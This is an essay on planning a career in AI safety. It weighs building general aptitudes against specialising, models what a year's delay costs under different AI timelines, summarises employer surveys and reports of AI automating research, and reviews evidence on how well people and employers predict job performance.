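Someone who can't get an AI safety job yet can keep preparing for one role, such as alignment researcher at a frontier company, or build skills that are useful in many roles. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that most people early in their careers should do the second. He suggested they choose an aptitude, a transferable type of skill such as managing projects or communicating ideas, and get very good at it. They can decide later where to use it.

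In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky imagines two project managers. One is learning the job to do it at an effective altruist organisation, while the other has no plan and wants to find out whether they are good at it. Twenty years later, effective altruist organisations have all the project managers they need, but an AI company has a new kind of job for someone who manages well. Karnofsky thinks the manager without a plan was asking the better question, which was whether to stick with this aptitude or try another.

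He prefers that question partly because people can answer it sooner. Raises and promotions are good evidence that a project manager will keep improving, but poor evidence about whether a particular job will be available in year 15 of a 20-year plan.

Karnofsky listed nine aptitudes and suggested how to tell whether someone is on track in each:

| Aptitude | Signs of being on track |
|---|---|
| Building and running organisations | Raises, promotions and close colleagues who would give a glowing reference |
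| Software engineering, information security | The same signs as for running organisations |
| Politics and bureaucracy | Fast promotion by the institution's own standards, at a pace the person can sustain |
| Academia | Success by the field's traditional standards |
| Research on big strategic questions | New and important points that respected people agree with, after about a year of full-time work |
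| Communication | Success in a job such as journalism, or an independent following, within two or three years |
| Entrepreneurship | Sound finances, good recruits and no clear disasters in the first couple of years |
| Community building | A regular group of ten or more, including a few very promising people, within one to three years |

### Why excelling anywhere might help

Karnofsky thinks employers want an incredible candidate much more than a great one, and a great one much more than a good one. He doubts people can usually predict differences between causes or career paths well enough to outweigh the advantage of excelling. People who excel also meet others who excel and get opportunities nobody could have planned for. For example, AI companies want impressive people on their boards, many of whom spent most of their careers doing something else.

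If the skill never leads to a job in AI safety, the person can still donate, interest successful friends in the problem, and stay ready to switch. Karnofsky thinks staying ready is hard, since it takes savings and a willingness to accept less pay and status. But he expects someone who manages it to do more good than someone struggling to keep a job that everyone in effective altruism admires.

Holden Karnofsky's evidence for building skills first comes mostly from looking at how people doing great work got there. His wife, Daniela Amodei, for example, learned to manage people at technology companies before she co-founded Anthropic. This method leaves out everyone who became excellent at something and never found a use for it, so we can't use it to estimate how often the strategy works.

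Staff at 80,000 Hours agreed with most of Karnofsky's advice, though they thought he probably put more weight on fit than they did. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that people often need to know a field and the people in it before they can get in. Karnofsky accepted this for policy advisers but not for managers, and pointed out that some of the best AI scientists he knew were biologists or physicists who had caught up very quickly.

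Wiblin also worried about people who can't be exceptional at anything but could be good at something important. If they concentrate on whatever they do best, they might end up with "the worst of both worlds", doing unimportant work without the rewards of being exceptional. Karnofsky replied that being good is still much better than being okay, and that he recommends only aptitudes likely to be useful. His reply seems right about skill but weaker about the surprise opportunities, since a seat on an AI company's board, for example, rarely goes to someone who is only fairly good at their job.

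80,000 Hours had also seen some of its readers make the opposite mistake of going into consulting to build career capital when they could already have got jobs as AI safety researchers. Karnofsky mostly agreed that they should have taken the AI jobs. He too tells people to find a way to work on AI once they are very good at what they do and no longer improving quickly. The disagreement is therefore mainly about beginners, and it depends on how much time they have.

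### What a year's delay costs

Building a transferable skill is worthwhile only if someone has time to become good at it and then use it, while training for a specific role is worthwhile only if the role still exists and matters when they are ready for it. If there are 20 years left for AI safety work, it is hard to predict which roles will meet that condition. If there are only three, today's job adverts are a fairly good guide, but there is little time to benefit from a long period of training.

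Todd's 2022 reply to Levin models how a one-year delay affects lifetime impact. It assumes that each year has a 5% chance of AI making all later work irrelevant, and that productivity grows 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level. Under these assumptions, the delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%. Most of this loss comes from doing every piece of work a year later, which makes it 5% less likely to count. The rest comes from losing a year at peak productivity before retirement.

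The table applies the same assumptions to other yearly chances over a 40-year career. A 5% yearly chance gives a loss of 6.8%, close to Todd's figure.

| Yearly chance that AI makes later work irrelevant | Years until the chance reaches 50% | Cost of a one-year delay | Productivity gain needed to justify it | Share of lifetime impact from the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 19 | 5.8% | 6% | 1% |
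| 5% | 14 | 6.8% | 7% | 1% |
| 10% | 7 | 10.6% | 12% | 3% |
| 20% | 3 | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| 30% | 2 | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The fourth column follows from the third. If a delay reduces a person's impact by 20%, they keep 80% of it and need to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as productive afterwards to break even.

The last column supports Karnofsky's view when timelines are long. At a 5% yearly chance, the first five years produce only 1% of a person's lifetime impact, so early jobs matter almost entirely for what they teach. A year at an ordinary technology company isn't a delay in Todd's sense if the person improves as quickly there as they would have in AI safety. They lose only the good they would have done directly that year, which for a beginner is less than 0.2% of their lifetime impact. At a 30% yearly chance, the first five years produce 43% of lifetime impact, so a beginner should care a lot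 about doing something useful now.

These figures depend on Todd's generous assumption that productivity peaks at 100 times its starting level. If it peaks at 10 times instead, the first five years account for 6% of lifetime impact at a 5% yearly chance. The loss from a delay hardly changes, at 6.0%.

Levin objected that the risk was probably lower in the next decade than it would be later. Todd tried a yearly risk of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, and the loss from a delay rose to 8%, even though the first decade had become safer. It rose because, under his assumptions, people do most of their good after the first decade, when the yearly risk is 7%. So the risk around the time when someone's work peaks matters most.

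Todd gives similar advice in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak, rather than exactly when very powerful AI will arrive. He thinks they still have time to invest in themselves under all but the shortest timelines. A new graduate and a senior government official can therefore hold the same view of AI and sensibly make different plans, because the official can already influence decisions.

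Dana, the hypothetical project manager, is more like the official. Suppose she is already at her most productive and has 20 years of work left. If the yearly chance is 5%, she would lose 7.8% of her remaining impact by taking a year out to retrain.

Timelines have shortened since 2022. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in May 2026, Todd reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a 60% chance that AI would be able to do AI research by itself by the end of 2028. If that immediately made all human work irrelevant, the yearly chance of irrelevance would be about 30%, as in the bottom row. It would probably take longer, so that row is a pessimistic reading of Clark's forecast. But someone who agrees with him should want a much better reason to train for a year than Todd's original 7% implies.

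### What AI safety employers expect to need

The value of training also depends on whether anyone will still need the skill. MATS has asked employers about this twice. Its 2024 study, based on 31 interviews, sorted people in technical AI safety into three types:

- **Connectors** think up new research directions and link theory to experiments. Paul Christiano is one of the study's examples.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and let the results guide the next one. Ethan Perez is its main example.
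- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects or communicating.

MATS Research repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, and this time included more policy organisations. The two studies compare as follows:

| Type | 2024 study | Late 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | In demand almost everywhere, above all at frontier companies | Still strongly preferred, but employers expect AI to do more of the day-to-day experimental work |
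| Connector | In little demand, because most small organisations already followed their founder's ideas | Most technical organisations expected this type to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifier | The top need at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | In growing demand, especially in policy |

Employers in the later study also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They thought research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance, would matter more. They also expected to value strategic judgement and skill at dealing with people and directing AI systems.

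Teams at frontier companies were already starting to let AI agents build entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could spot and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI wrote, which produced tangled code that somebody had to rewrite. AI was therefore raising the standard for new engineers.

Policy employers, by contrast, said many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, for example which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government, where they have to build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins.

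These impressions come from a small number of interviews, fewer of them about policy than about research. Interviews with existing employers also tend to understate the need for Connectors, because many Connectors would start their own organisations.

MATS said it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. Interviewees' predictions differed in 2024, but by late 2025 most technical organisations agreed about Connectors. This agreement makes the forecast more credible, though the organisations may simply have been watching the same AI tools improve.

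Iterators are comparatively easy to train, but if the forecast is right, someone who starts training now may finish just as employers need fewer of them. Connectors may be in demand by then, but they are hard to train and usually contribute little until they have years of experience. The 2024 study found that some Iterators develop good taste by running many experiments and discussing them widely, and can then fill roles meant for Connectors. Running experiments may therefore still be good training even if AI soon does it better, as long as the beginner also practises choosing which experiments to run.

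### How far automation has got

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where Anthropic published the estimate, proposes ways for the public to track how much AI is building its successors.

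Leading a quarter of the work doesn't make research much faster. If Claude's 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This fits Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that Anthropic said in August it thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

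Google DeepMind has given a more mixed account. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, though AI was writing most of its production code. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, for example if AI is doing a lot of the work but progress is getting harder, so the overall pace stays steady. Kavukcuoglu spoke after the lab had released four models in five weeks, and he had an interest in presenting its methods as advanced.

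At the lab, the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. An engineer there needs to be good at guiding and correcting AI, and a beginner who can only write code to someone else's specification has little to add.

### Which skills keep their value?

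Karnofsky said in 2021 that an aptitude would stick with someone throughout their career, whatever cause they went into. The skill may well stay, but AI can make it much less valuable. Transferable skills protect people if a different problem comes to matter most, but not if AI learns to do the same work in every industry at once, as it has with much of software engineering.

AI often makes a skill more valuable before making it worthless. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly, a researcher could spend all their time on the remaining 10% and complete ten times as many projects. Anyone good at that 10% would be worth far more than before, until AI could do that part too.

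Todd gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines halved the number of staff a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for about 20 years. Teller employment fell only when people began banking on their phones. Todd expects the skills that stay valuable longest to be those that are hard to automate fully with AI, such as building relationships and making judgements in messy situations, and those that make AI more useful.

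For AI safety, this seems to favour managing people, working in government and setting research priorities over doing well-defined technical tasks. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reached a similar view of research in a note for a team that does and funds alignment work. He expected AI to do nearly all well-specified execution, such as running a known test on a new model, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He thought it would take longer to automate turning a vague worry into a precise question, for example by defining "deceptive alignment" (when a model only pretends to share its designers' goals) clearly enough to test for it. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as good at this within 18 months, but not to replace their judgement.

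Africa concluded that the field should stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and invest heavily in senior researchers with good taste. The employers MATS interviewed didn't go that far, as they still wanted Iterators. Africa acknowledged two weaknesses in his argument. He knew of no good test of how well AI formalises problems, and he thought AI might be able to acquire taste by searching through many possibilities.

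Research taste may already be less safe than he hoped. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Choosing a research agenda is a bigger decision, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good, which gives AI less feedback to learn from. Still, a student who plans to spend five years developing better taste than AI is taking a big risk.

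Skills that depend on trust are probably safe from automation for longer. A legislator may want advice from someone they have known for years even if an AI could write a better memo. But trust protects only the part of the job that needs a person, so a policy adviser who mostly summarises documents is about as exposed to automation as a junior programmer.

Todd doesn't think anyone can find a permanently safe skill. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), he advises people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. That favours people who learn quickly and can afford to change jobs, so savings may be more useful than another qualification.

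### The case for specialising

Being excellent elsewhere is of limited use if AI safety employers can't recognise it. MATS found that employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Academic references counted for little because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Someone who excels in another industry for ten years will have strong references, but from people these employers don't know.

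Some knowledge is also hard to get outside the field. The 2024 study concluded that by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to do a lot of it, preferably with other people who do it. By contrast, organisations often hired good Amplifiers with little experience of the field. So an early start matters more for a future Connector than for a future operations manager.

Suppose Leila, a student, can either train for one particular policy role or build general management skills. The specialist training will let her do 3 units of good a year if the role still exists and matters when she finishes, and 1 unit if it doesn't. The general skills will let her do 2 units a year either way. She should specialise if there is more than a 50% chance that the role will still exist and matter by then.

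If there is a 15% chance each year that the role disappears or stops mattering, the chance that it still exists and matters is 72% after two years of training but only 44% after five. Leila can therefore expect 2.4 units a year if the training takes two years and 1.9 if it takes five, so she should specialise in the first case but not the second.

The answer would change if Leila's specialist training were more useful in other policy jobs. Karnofsky notes that people who have worked on science and technology in government can often move into AI policy without having worked on AI all along, and people can presumably move from AI policy into other science and technology work too. If Leila's training were worth 1.5 units in other policy jobs instead of 1, she could expect 2.2 units a year even after five years of training, and specialising would again be the better choice.

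## How well do people judge their own abilities?

Leila and Dana have to guess how good they would be at a job they have never done, and their first evidence is their own opinion. Psychologists have compared such opinions with actual performance in thousands of studies. People know something about their own abilities, but much less than most of us would expect.

In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with a measure such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's opinion. The average correlation was 0.29. By Dunlap's formula, this means that if we pick two people at random, the one who rates their own ability higher performs better 59% of the time.

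A correlation this low means people should heavily discount an extreme opinion of themselves. Someone whose self-rating is higher than 90% of other people's should expect to perform at about the 64th percentile. In the lognormal example of research output, people whose self-rating is one standard deviation above average would produce about 45% more than people with an average self-rating. If self-ratings were perfectly accurate, the first group would produce 3.6 times as much as the second.

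### What makes self-ratings more accurate?

The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.63, though all but one were below 0.4. The average for job skills in general was 0.26. The highest correlation was for foreign-language skill, where people soon find out whether others understand them. The lowest was for non-verbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, where people rarely learn how often they are wrong. Grantmakers may have a similar problem, because they rarely see what the projects they rejected would have achieved.

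Zell and Krizan also compared the conditions under which people rated themselves:

| More accurate | Less accurate | Meta-analyses behind each figure |
|---|---|---|
| Specific skill (0.28) | General ability (0.18) | 7 |
| Objective score (0.30) | Someone's judgement of the work (0.22) | 4 |
| Familiar task (0.32) | Unfamiliar task (0.26) | 2 |
| Simple task (0.32) | Highly complex task (0.20) | 2 |
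| Rating after the task (0.29) | Rating before the task (0.27) | 4 |

Most of these gaps are small, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether they could be due to chance. But they mostly go in the expected direction, which suggests that newcomers to AI safety will find it harder to judge their own abilities. Research on an open problem and running a programme are both complex and unfamiliar, and the quality of the work is usually a matter of opinion. The easiest of these conditions to change is how specific the question is. "Could I reproduce this paper's main experiment in two weeks?" is a better question than "Would I be a good researcher?", and "Could I get eight busy people to finish a report on time?" is better than "Am I a good manager?"

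People judge their performance hardly any more accurately after doing a task than before it. One reason may be that people with a low opinion of their ability find a task harder than people with a high opinion do, even when both get the same score. A beginner who struggles through a first experiment and decides they have no talent may therefore be repeating what they already believed. They would learn more from a score or someone else's assessment.

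These correlations probably understate a little how well people know their own abilities, because the measures of performance are imperfect too. For example, a supervisor who barely knows an employee's work can rate it wrongly when the employee has judged it correctly. In ten of the meta-analyses, correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, which still leaves self-assessments far from reliable.

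Newer studies have found almost the same result. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) pooled 115 samples with 36,833 people and found a correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and measured intelligence. People judged their numerical ability better than their verbal or spatial ability. An earlier version of the analysis, *You (don’t) know best what you can do* (Patzl, 2021), covered 98 studies and found a correlation of 0.31. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis in the Journal of Exercise, Movement, and Sport, found 0.32. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Patzl and colleagues took their older data from one of the 22 meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan had used. Still, no meta-analysis of this literature has found that people judge their own abilities well.

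These correlations don't show whether people rate themselves too highly. If everyone overestimated their IQ by 20 points, self-ratings and test scores would correlate perfectly. An error like that would be fairly harmless for Dana. If she overrated her fit for both research and programme management by 20%, the ratio between them would stay the same, and so would her choice between the two jobs.

The published correlations measure how well self-ratings rank different people on one ability, but Dana has to compare two of her own abilities. Some of the error in self-ratings arises because some people are more confident than others about everything, and that part largely cancels out when one person compares two jobs. Dana may therefore be better at judging which job suits her than a correlation of 0.29 suggests. But she has spent ten years managing projects and has never done research, so her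 two estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning published the experiments behind the popular idea that incompetent people are too incompetent to notice. They gave Cornell University students tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how well they had done. On a logic test, the bottom quarter scored at around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter slightly underestimated themselves.

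Kruger and Dunning thought that the lack of skill that makes people perform badly also keeps them from seeing that they perform badly. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and be unable to see what is wrong with them.

The pattern is easy to reproduce. In the sports journal's meta-analysis, the lowest quarter of performers overestimated their standing by 37 percentile points on average, and the highest quarter underestimated theirs by 20. The bottom quarter of any group has an average percentile rank of about 12, and the top quarter about 88, so the weakest performers placed themselves near the 50th percentile and the strongest near the 68th. The two groups' estimates were fairly similar, but the stronger group correctly placed itself higher.

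We would get a chart like this even if weak performers judged themselves as well as anyone else. Suppose nobody has any idea how good they are, and everyone guesses at random, with an average guess at the 60th percentile. On average, the bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by about 48 points and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 28. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people at the extremes on one tend to be closer to the average on the other. The gap is larger at the bottom because people tend to rate themselves above average.

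Luck on the test adds to the effect. The original experiments used the same score to rank the students and to measure how far off their self-estimates were. A student who had a bad day was therefore more likely to land in the bottom quarter, and would also seem overconfident if they rated themselves by their usual performance.

The limits of a marking scale can also distort a chart of predicted against actual marks. A student who deserves 97 out of 100 can overestimate their mark by at most 3 points but underestimate it by far more, and the reverse applies near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, used this to explain how 665 economics students in Moscow predicted their exam marks. They modelled each prediction as the true mark plus random error, cut off near 0 and 100, and the resulting curve closely follows the students' predictions.

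Their data don't quite support their conclusion that the effect is purely statistical. The average mark was about 40, so most students were far from either end of the scale. The best-fitting curve also assumes random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while that of the students' actual errors was 13. The limits of the scale can produce a Dunning-Kruger chart, but they probably explain only part of this one.

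The best test of Kruger and Dunning's explanation is an experiment by McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 students and graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh, a series of visual puzzles with a missing piece. The first 48 puzzles measured each person's skill. Participants then did another 90, rating their confidence after each, and estimated how well they had done on those 90. Because skill and error in self-estimates were measured on separate puzzles, bad luck on one set could no longer both lower a person's skill score and make them seem overconfident.

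The less skilled still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of -0.57 between skill and the error in people's estimates of their rank. McIntosh and colleagues then used the confidence ratings to see whether poor self-monitoring was the cause. Weaker participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information to go on, and they used that information as well as stronger participants used theirs. They were also, appropriately, less confident than the stronger participants.

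In a statistical model of the relationship between skill and error, differences in performance accounted for -0.69 and self-monitoring for +0.15, so self-monitoring slightly weakened the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Weak participants overestimated themselves mainly because they scored badly while making vague guesses like everyone else's.

The study used only one kind of puzzle, and university students are a fairly able group, so the result may not hold for people who are completely out of their depth. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) tested 281 people, also mostly students. The usual chart showed a Dunning-Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. With better statistical methods, the paper found some support for the effect only in verbal intelligence, where lower scorers tended to know less about their own level. Verbal skill is close to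 Kruger and Dunning's grammar example, so their explanation may be right for some abilities.

The sports journal's meta-analysis favours a psychological explanation, on the grounds that the size of people's errors depends on factors such as the type of task and when they make their estimate. That argument is weak, because anything that makes self-estimates less accurate also increases regression to the mean.

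Whichever side is right, people who would be bad at a job will often think they would be about average. But higher self-ratings go with better performance in all 22 of Zell and Krizan's meta-analyses, so a newcomer who feels sure they could do the work has slightly more reason to try it than one who doesn't.

### Predicting performance in an untried job

In most of this research, people judge something they can already do or have just done. Leila needs to predict how well she will do policy work after years of training, and that also depends on how fast she learns and what the work is really like.

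To test people's self-assessments properly, researchers would have to ask them to predict their performance in a job they had never done, put all of them in the job regardless of their predictions, and measure the results a few years later. Few employers would agree to that. Ordinarily, people who expect to be bad at a job mostly don't take it, so there is no data on whether they were right.

The closest evidence comes from people predicting their performance in a job they already have. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) compared truck drivers' forecasts of their own weekly productivity with what they achieved over two years. According to Quartz's *companies benefit when their workers are cocky*, 895 drivers forecast how many miles they would drive. They tended to predict too many, and kept doing so. This suggests that feedback alone doesn't cure overconfidence, since miles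 are easy to count and the drivers had a new result every week.

Hoffman and Burks also found that drivers who expected to be more productive were less likely to quit, all else equal. People who overrate how well they do their current job could therefore stay in the wrong one. Dana has ten years of results as a project manager, but she could still be overrating herself, which would make research look worse by comparison.

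The Moscow students did better than the truckers. They predicted their marks after seeing half the exam questions, and could earn a bonus point by coming within three marks of their actual mark. Their average prediction was only about one mark too low, but individual students were often wrong by more than ten marks.

Performance in an untried job should be harder to predict than either of these. The Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self* describes what Dunning called "the problem of the new", the tendency of chief executives and entrepreneurs to be overconfident when they move into unfamiliar areas. Someone who has never worked in government may not know which skills a job there needs, and so can't rate themselves on those skills.

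As a rough calculation, suppose Leila's opinion of her present skill correlates with that skill at 0.29, and present skill correlates at 0.5 with performance five years later. If her opinion has no other connection to her future performance, the two correlate at 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.15. Someone using such opinions to guess which of two people will perform better would be right 55% of the time. The 0.5 is invented, and Leila may know useful things about herself that her present skill doesn't reflect, such as how hard she is willing to work. Even so, she shouldn't accept or turn down a policy job mainly because of how good she imagines she would be.

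### When do other people judge better?

*Flawed Self-Assessment* (2004), by Dunning, Chip Heath and Jerry Suls, reviewed research on self-judgement and concluded that other people can sometimes predict someone's performance more accurately than that person can. Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect* describes two of the best-known examples. In a 1989 study, trainee surgeons' ratings of their own skill were unrelated to their scores on a standard exam, but ratings by their supervisors and by equally inexperienced colleagues were strongly related to those scores. In a 1991 study of naval officers, colleagues' ratings of leadership predicted who would be recommended for early promotion, but the officers' own ratings didn't.

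The surgeons are the stronger example because an exam score is fairly objective, while a recommendation for promotion is an opinion. An officer who impressed colleagues without being a good leader may have impressed superiors in the same way.

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) that people judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, while others judge them better on traits that everyone wants to have, such as intelligence. She tested this on 165 volunteers, who took an IQ test, joined a group discussion with no leader, and gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies in front of stern-faced experimenters (Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, 2010). Vazire then compared their behaviour with their own ratings and other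 people's ratings of them.

Friends judged the volunteers' intelligence and creativity better than the volunteers did, though the volunteers were better judges of their own anxiety. Everyone, including strangers, could see who was outgoing. Vazire adds in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that friends and family often rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, but still rated the smarter people higher. Some people rated their own intelligence too high and others too low, and these self-ratings had almost no relationship to the test scores.

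So Dana shouldn't give much weight to a friend telling her she would be a great researcher, since the friend may say that to everyone. She would learn more by asking the friend which of the two jobs she would do better, or whether she is stronger than someone they both know who already does research.

Vazire's rule doesn't always work. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested Austrian pupils on six abilities and asked two randomly chosen classmates to rate each of them. Among the 215 pupils aged about 18, these were the correlations with the test results:

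| Ability | Pupil's own rating | Two classmates' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Handling other people's emotions | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Handling one's own emotions | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Originality | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Spatial | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Verbal | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The pupils judged their own abilities more accurately than their classmates judged them, except for verbal ability. The pupils had an advantage because they rated each ability straight after taking the test for it, while their classmates rated them at the end of the session and weren't necessarily close friends. The result for handling other people's emotions is also hard to apply to management, because the test asked pupils to choose the best response to a written situation, which is easier than finding the right response in a tense meeting. Scientific American gives an average correlation of only 0.17 for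 interpersonal skills and 0.04 for managerial competence.

The surgeons' colleagues had watched them work, while the pupils' classmates had probably seen little of their spatial reasoning. This suggests asking people who have seen the relevant work, even if they are no more senior than the person asking. A former colleague can say a lot about how Dana runs a project but may know nothing about her research ability.

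Other people's opinions are useful even when each is no better than one's own, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose five people, including Dana, each have an opinion that correlates at 0.3 with her performance and at 0.3 with each of the others' opinions. The average of the five then correlates with her performance at

0.3 × √(5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)) = 0.45

Asking five people about Dana raises the chance of picking the better of two people from 60% to 65%. Even asking an unlimited number would only raise the correlation to 0.55. The gain is smaller if the five have already discussed Dana with each other.

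### Surrounded by strong researchers

People judge their abilities partly by comparing themselves with those around them. Zell and Krizan note that people often compare themselves with others even when a question doesn't mention anyone else. One result is that pupils at more selective schools tend to have a lower opinion of their academic ability than equally able pupils at less selective schools, because their classmates are stronger. Educational psychologists call this the big-fish-little-pond effect.

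Selective fellowships put AI safety newcomers in the same position. Suppose Leila is better than 90% of newcomers at research and better than 70% at managing people. She joins a fellowship that admits only the top tenth of newcomers by research ability, regardless of how well they manage people. She is now one of the weakest researchers in the fellowship but still a better manager than most of the other fellows. She could easily conclude that she is a natural manager who should give up on research, although her abilities haven't changed.

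Moving into management might still be right for her, for instance if employers are short of managers. But her belief that she is bad at research is a poor reason to move, because she is comparing her research with that of people chosen for research, while comparing her management with that of people who may never have managed anyone.

Leila's low rank among the fellows is still a reasonable estimate of her fit if they are the people who will get the research jobs, but it becomes misleading if many of the people in those jobs are weaker than the fellows.

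Nobody knows how strongly this effect applies to adults entering AI safety, since most research on it concerns school pupils. Getting into a selective programme may also raise someone's opinion of themselves, which would partly offset the effect. But since newcomers mostly meet would-be researchers, they will tend to underrate their research ability and overrate their other skills.

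## Which early signals predict who will do well?

Employers also have to predict how well someone will do a job, and psychologists have compared these predictions with later performance for a century. The best single methods correlate with performance at about 0.4, which is better than most self-assessments but leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained.

For years the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave higher figures. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, went back through the research and lowered most of them:

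| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low end across settings | Chance of picking the better of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 | 56% |
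| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 | 52% |

A structured interview asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers the same way. A work sample is a piece of the job done as a test. The last column applies Dunlap's formula to the newer figures. About one in ten settings falls below the "low end", so a badly designed structured interview can turn out no better than an ordinary chat.

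The methods at the top of the table test people on the job itself or something close to it, so they are less useful to a beginner like Leila, who can't show knowledge she hasn't acquired yet. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that cognitive tests have long been very good at predicting how well people learn, though nobody has yet rechecked the older figures behind this in the same way.

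Going by the figure for experience, Dana's ten years of managing projects barely predict how she compares with other project managers. Her achievements in those years may predict it better.

Combining methods improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six methods together, including a structured interview, a cognitive test and a scored questionnaire about the applicant's past, have a correlation of 0.61 with job performance. An employer using all six would still pick the better of two applicants only 71% of the time.

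### Why the figures fell

The revision concerns range restriction, which weakens a correlation when a study includes only people with similar scores. Suppose a test correlates with performance at 0.5 among all applicants, and an employer hires the top half by test score. Their scores are only 60% as spread out as those of all applicants, and the correlation among them drops to 0.33. An employer who looked only at its own staff would therefore underestimate how well the test predicts performance among applicants.

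Psychologists can correct for this if they know how much narrower the range of scores became. They usually don't know, because about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and nobody had tested the original applicants. Earlier reviewers took the correction from the few studies that did have applicants' scores and applied it to all the others. One review of interviews corrected 245 studies using figures from 14.

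Sackett and colleagues think this was a mistake, because existing staff were mostly hired on some other basis. If an employer hires more than one in ten applicants, using an interview that correlates with a cognitive test at 0.5 or less, the test scores of its staff will still be at least 90% as spread out as those of the applicants, so the right correction is small.

Schmidt and Hunter's figure for cognitive tests shows how much statistical corrections matter. The raw correlation, from studies of an American government test, was 0.28. Correcting for supervisors' disagreement about employees' performance raised it to 0.36. Correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.51, on the assumption that employees' scores were only 67% as spread out as applicants' scores. In a later set of 264 studies of the same test, employees' scores were 94% as spread out. Sackett and colleagues dropped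 the range restriction correction, added other studies and arrived at 0.31.

Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues went too far. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) finds no compelling evidence that restriction is milder among existing staff. It cites older reviews in which studies of staff and studies of applicants found roughly the same raw correlations, and argues that making no correction amounts to assuming there was no restriction. It proposes estimating the applicants' spread from national norms, reduced by about 10%. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction can be severe in particular studies but find it implausible that it was severe in the average study.

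In a rare direct test, Fine (2025) gave the same assessment to two groups, of 2,942 and 2,880 people, from two large financial institutions. One group consisted of existing customers or staff, and the other of applicants before any had been screened out. The correlations didn't differ significantly between the groups, which supports the revision, but only for this one assessment.

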